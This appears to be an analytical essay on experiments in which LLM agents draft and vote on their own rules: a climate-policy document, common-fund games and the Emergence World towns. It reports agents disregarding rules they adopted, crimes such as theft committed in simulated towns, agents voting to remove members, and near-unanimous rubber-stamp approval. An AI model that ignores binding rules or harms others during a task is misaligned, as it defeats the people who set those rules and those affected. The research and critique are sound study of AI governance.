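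### Simulations of an evolving document

Finanser and Talmon tested 64 versions of these rules with agents running on GPT-4o-mini. The agents wrote a city's climate policy, and their assigned positions ranged from active resistance to strong support. At each step, a randomly chosen agent saw the vote totals, its own votes and the current document, then either voted or proposed a paragraph of at most 20 words. Runs lasted 150 or 250 steps for groups of 20 agents and 250 steps for groups of 40. They ran each version five times.

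Stability was the share of events that left the document unchanged. Documents were more stable in shorter runs, while longer runs allowed greater satisfaction. Larger groups were more satisfied with their documents but changed them more often. No version was best on both measures, so a designer has to decide how much change is acceptable.

In one example with a 70 per cent threshold, 20 agents produced these votes in 50 events:

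| Paragraph | For | Against | In the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create community gardens | 12 | 5 | Yes |
| Keep current farming practices | 5 | 4 | No |
| Run workshops on sustainable gardening | 3 | 0 | Yes |

The community gardens had 70.6 per cent approval, so one more opposing vote would have removed them. The workshops got in with the support of only three of the 20 agents, because the rule ignored agents that had not voted. Some other versions required a minimum level of approval to prevent this.

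The procedure may have understated how stable the documents could be. Agents could not leave the document alone and were instructed not to repeat a vote, so an agent that had voted on every paragraph had to change a vote or propose something new. A document can also score well on stability because it has few paragraphs. In a separate simulation with simple programmed agents in two opposed clusters, the final document averaged 54 paragraphs under rules with no time effect and 14 under the discounted rules.

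### Six agents amending their own rules

Niranjani and colleagues had six agents write and amend constitutions by simple majority. They compared these constitutions with rules from an automated search, which tried out constitutions in repeated simulations and kept those that scored well. In the common-fund game, each agent received 10 tokens per round and chose how many to contribute. The software multiplied the fund by 1.5 and divided it equally.

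Each group's score depended mainly on its average wealth and could reach about 0.6 in practice. Agents averaged 0.472 with the search's rules, 0.376 with rules they wrote themselves, and 0.336 with no rules. The search's rules also did better than the agents' own in the grid game, 0.458 to 0.319. In the trading game, neither method did better than having no rules.

The experimenters then repeated the common-fund game with smaller multipliers, and kept the search's rules as they were.

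| Multiplier | No rules | Agents' own rules | Rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The scores are comparable only within each row, because the wealth needed for a full score changes with the multiplier. At a multiplier of 0.75, every contribution shrinks the total, but the search's rules still required agents to contribute all 10 tokens. Because nobody could amend the rules, agents that followed them did worse than agents with no rules.

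The experiment is weaker evidence that agents can repair an outdated text. At each multiplier, the agents started with a blank constitution and already knew the multiplier, so they never had to repeal a rule that had once worked. Niranjani and colleagues suggest starting with rules from a search and letting agents amend them. A useful test would change the multiplier halfway through such a game and compare several amendment thresholds.

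Of the 30 groups that wrote their own rules, 29 adopted some kind of administrative penalty, such as a smaller share of resources for agents that contributed too little. None proposed that agents pay to punish one another. No software enforced the penalties. The agents read the rules and decided whether to comply, so even a penalty adopted unanimously would not have taken effect automatically.

Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of the gap in scores to the missing punishment rule, but their own data give a reason to doubt this. The appendix defines conflict in the common-fund game as the share of tokens spent on punishment and reports a conflict score of zero in every run, which would mean that no agent ever punished anyone. The threat of punishment alone may explain the gap, but so could the plain instruction to contribute 10 tokens.

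The study also doesn't show that majority rule held the agents back, since every group used the same threshold. A different threshold might have changed which amendments passed. A stricter one, for example, might have stopped the agents in one grid game from cutting a penalty from 10 to 5 per cent, but the published results don't include the vote counts needed to check.

### When nearly every vote is yes

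The simulated towns in *Emergence World* began with bans on theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Proposals needed 70 per cent approval and, according to Akkil and colleagues, only eligible agents who were present at the town hall could vote. If four of a town's ten agents were there, three votes could pass a proposal, so an agent that wanted to block a change had to attend.

In the Claude town, the agents cast an average of 5.7 votes per proposal, and 98 per cent of votes were in favour. Fortune (2026) reported 332 votes in favour, but in the company's own account 332 is the total number of votes. In that account, Akkil and colleagues say the voting record suggests a "rubber-stamp dynamic", with little meaningful dissent.

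The threshold matters little to such a group. Suppose ten agents vote on each proposal, and each independently votes yes with the same probability. The table shows the share of proposals that would pass.

| Chance of a yes vote | 6 votes needed | 7 votes | 10 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 82% |
| 85% | 99% | 95% | 20% |
| 55% | 50% | 27% | 0.3% |

At 98 per cent approval, moving from a simple majority to a 70 per cent rule changes almost nothing, and even under unanimity most proposals pass. At 55 per cent, close to the figure for the mixed town, the same move nearly halves the number that pass. The table assumes that agents vote independently. This is a strong assumption, since agents may follow one another's votes, in which case unanimity would block fewer proposals than the table shows.

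The agents might have approved most proposals because they discussed their ideas beforehand and proposed only those with wide support, so a high approval rate does not show that they failed to judge the proposals. An experimenter could test their judgment by adding proposals that clearly harm the town and seeing whether the agents reject them. If the agents approve them, raising the threshold is unlikely to help, and the group needs some other check, such as testing each rule's effects before it comes into force.

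The outcomes do not support the company's view that approval rates of 55 to 85 per cent, as in the Gemini, Grok and mixed towns, go with healthier deliberation. The Claude town recorded no crimes and kept all ten agents. The Gemini town recorded 683 crimes, the mixed town had only three survivors, and the Grok town lost all its agents in about four days. The towns ran on different models, so the voting patterns may have had little to do with these results.

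Passing a rule also did not mean it would be enforced. The towns had a police station and a tool for reporting crimes, but *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) notes that reports had no effect and no crime was punished. A higher voting threshold for the ban on theft would not have stopped agents from ignoring it.

Other decisions took effect at once, including transfers of resources and the removal of agents. In the mixed town, an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. A vote to remove a member may warrant a higher threshold, as with expulsion from Rehm's fishery.
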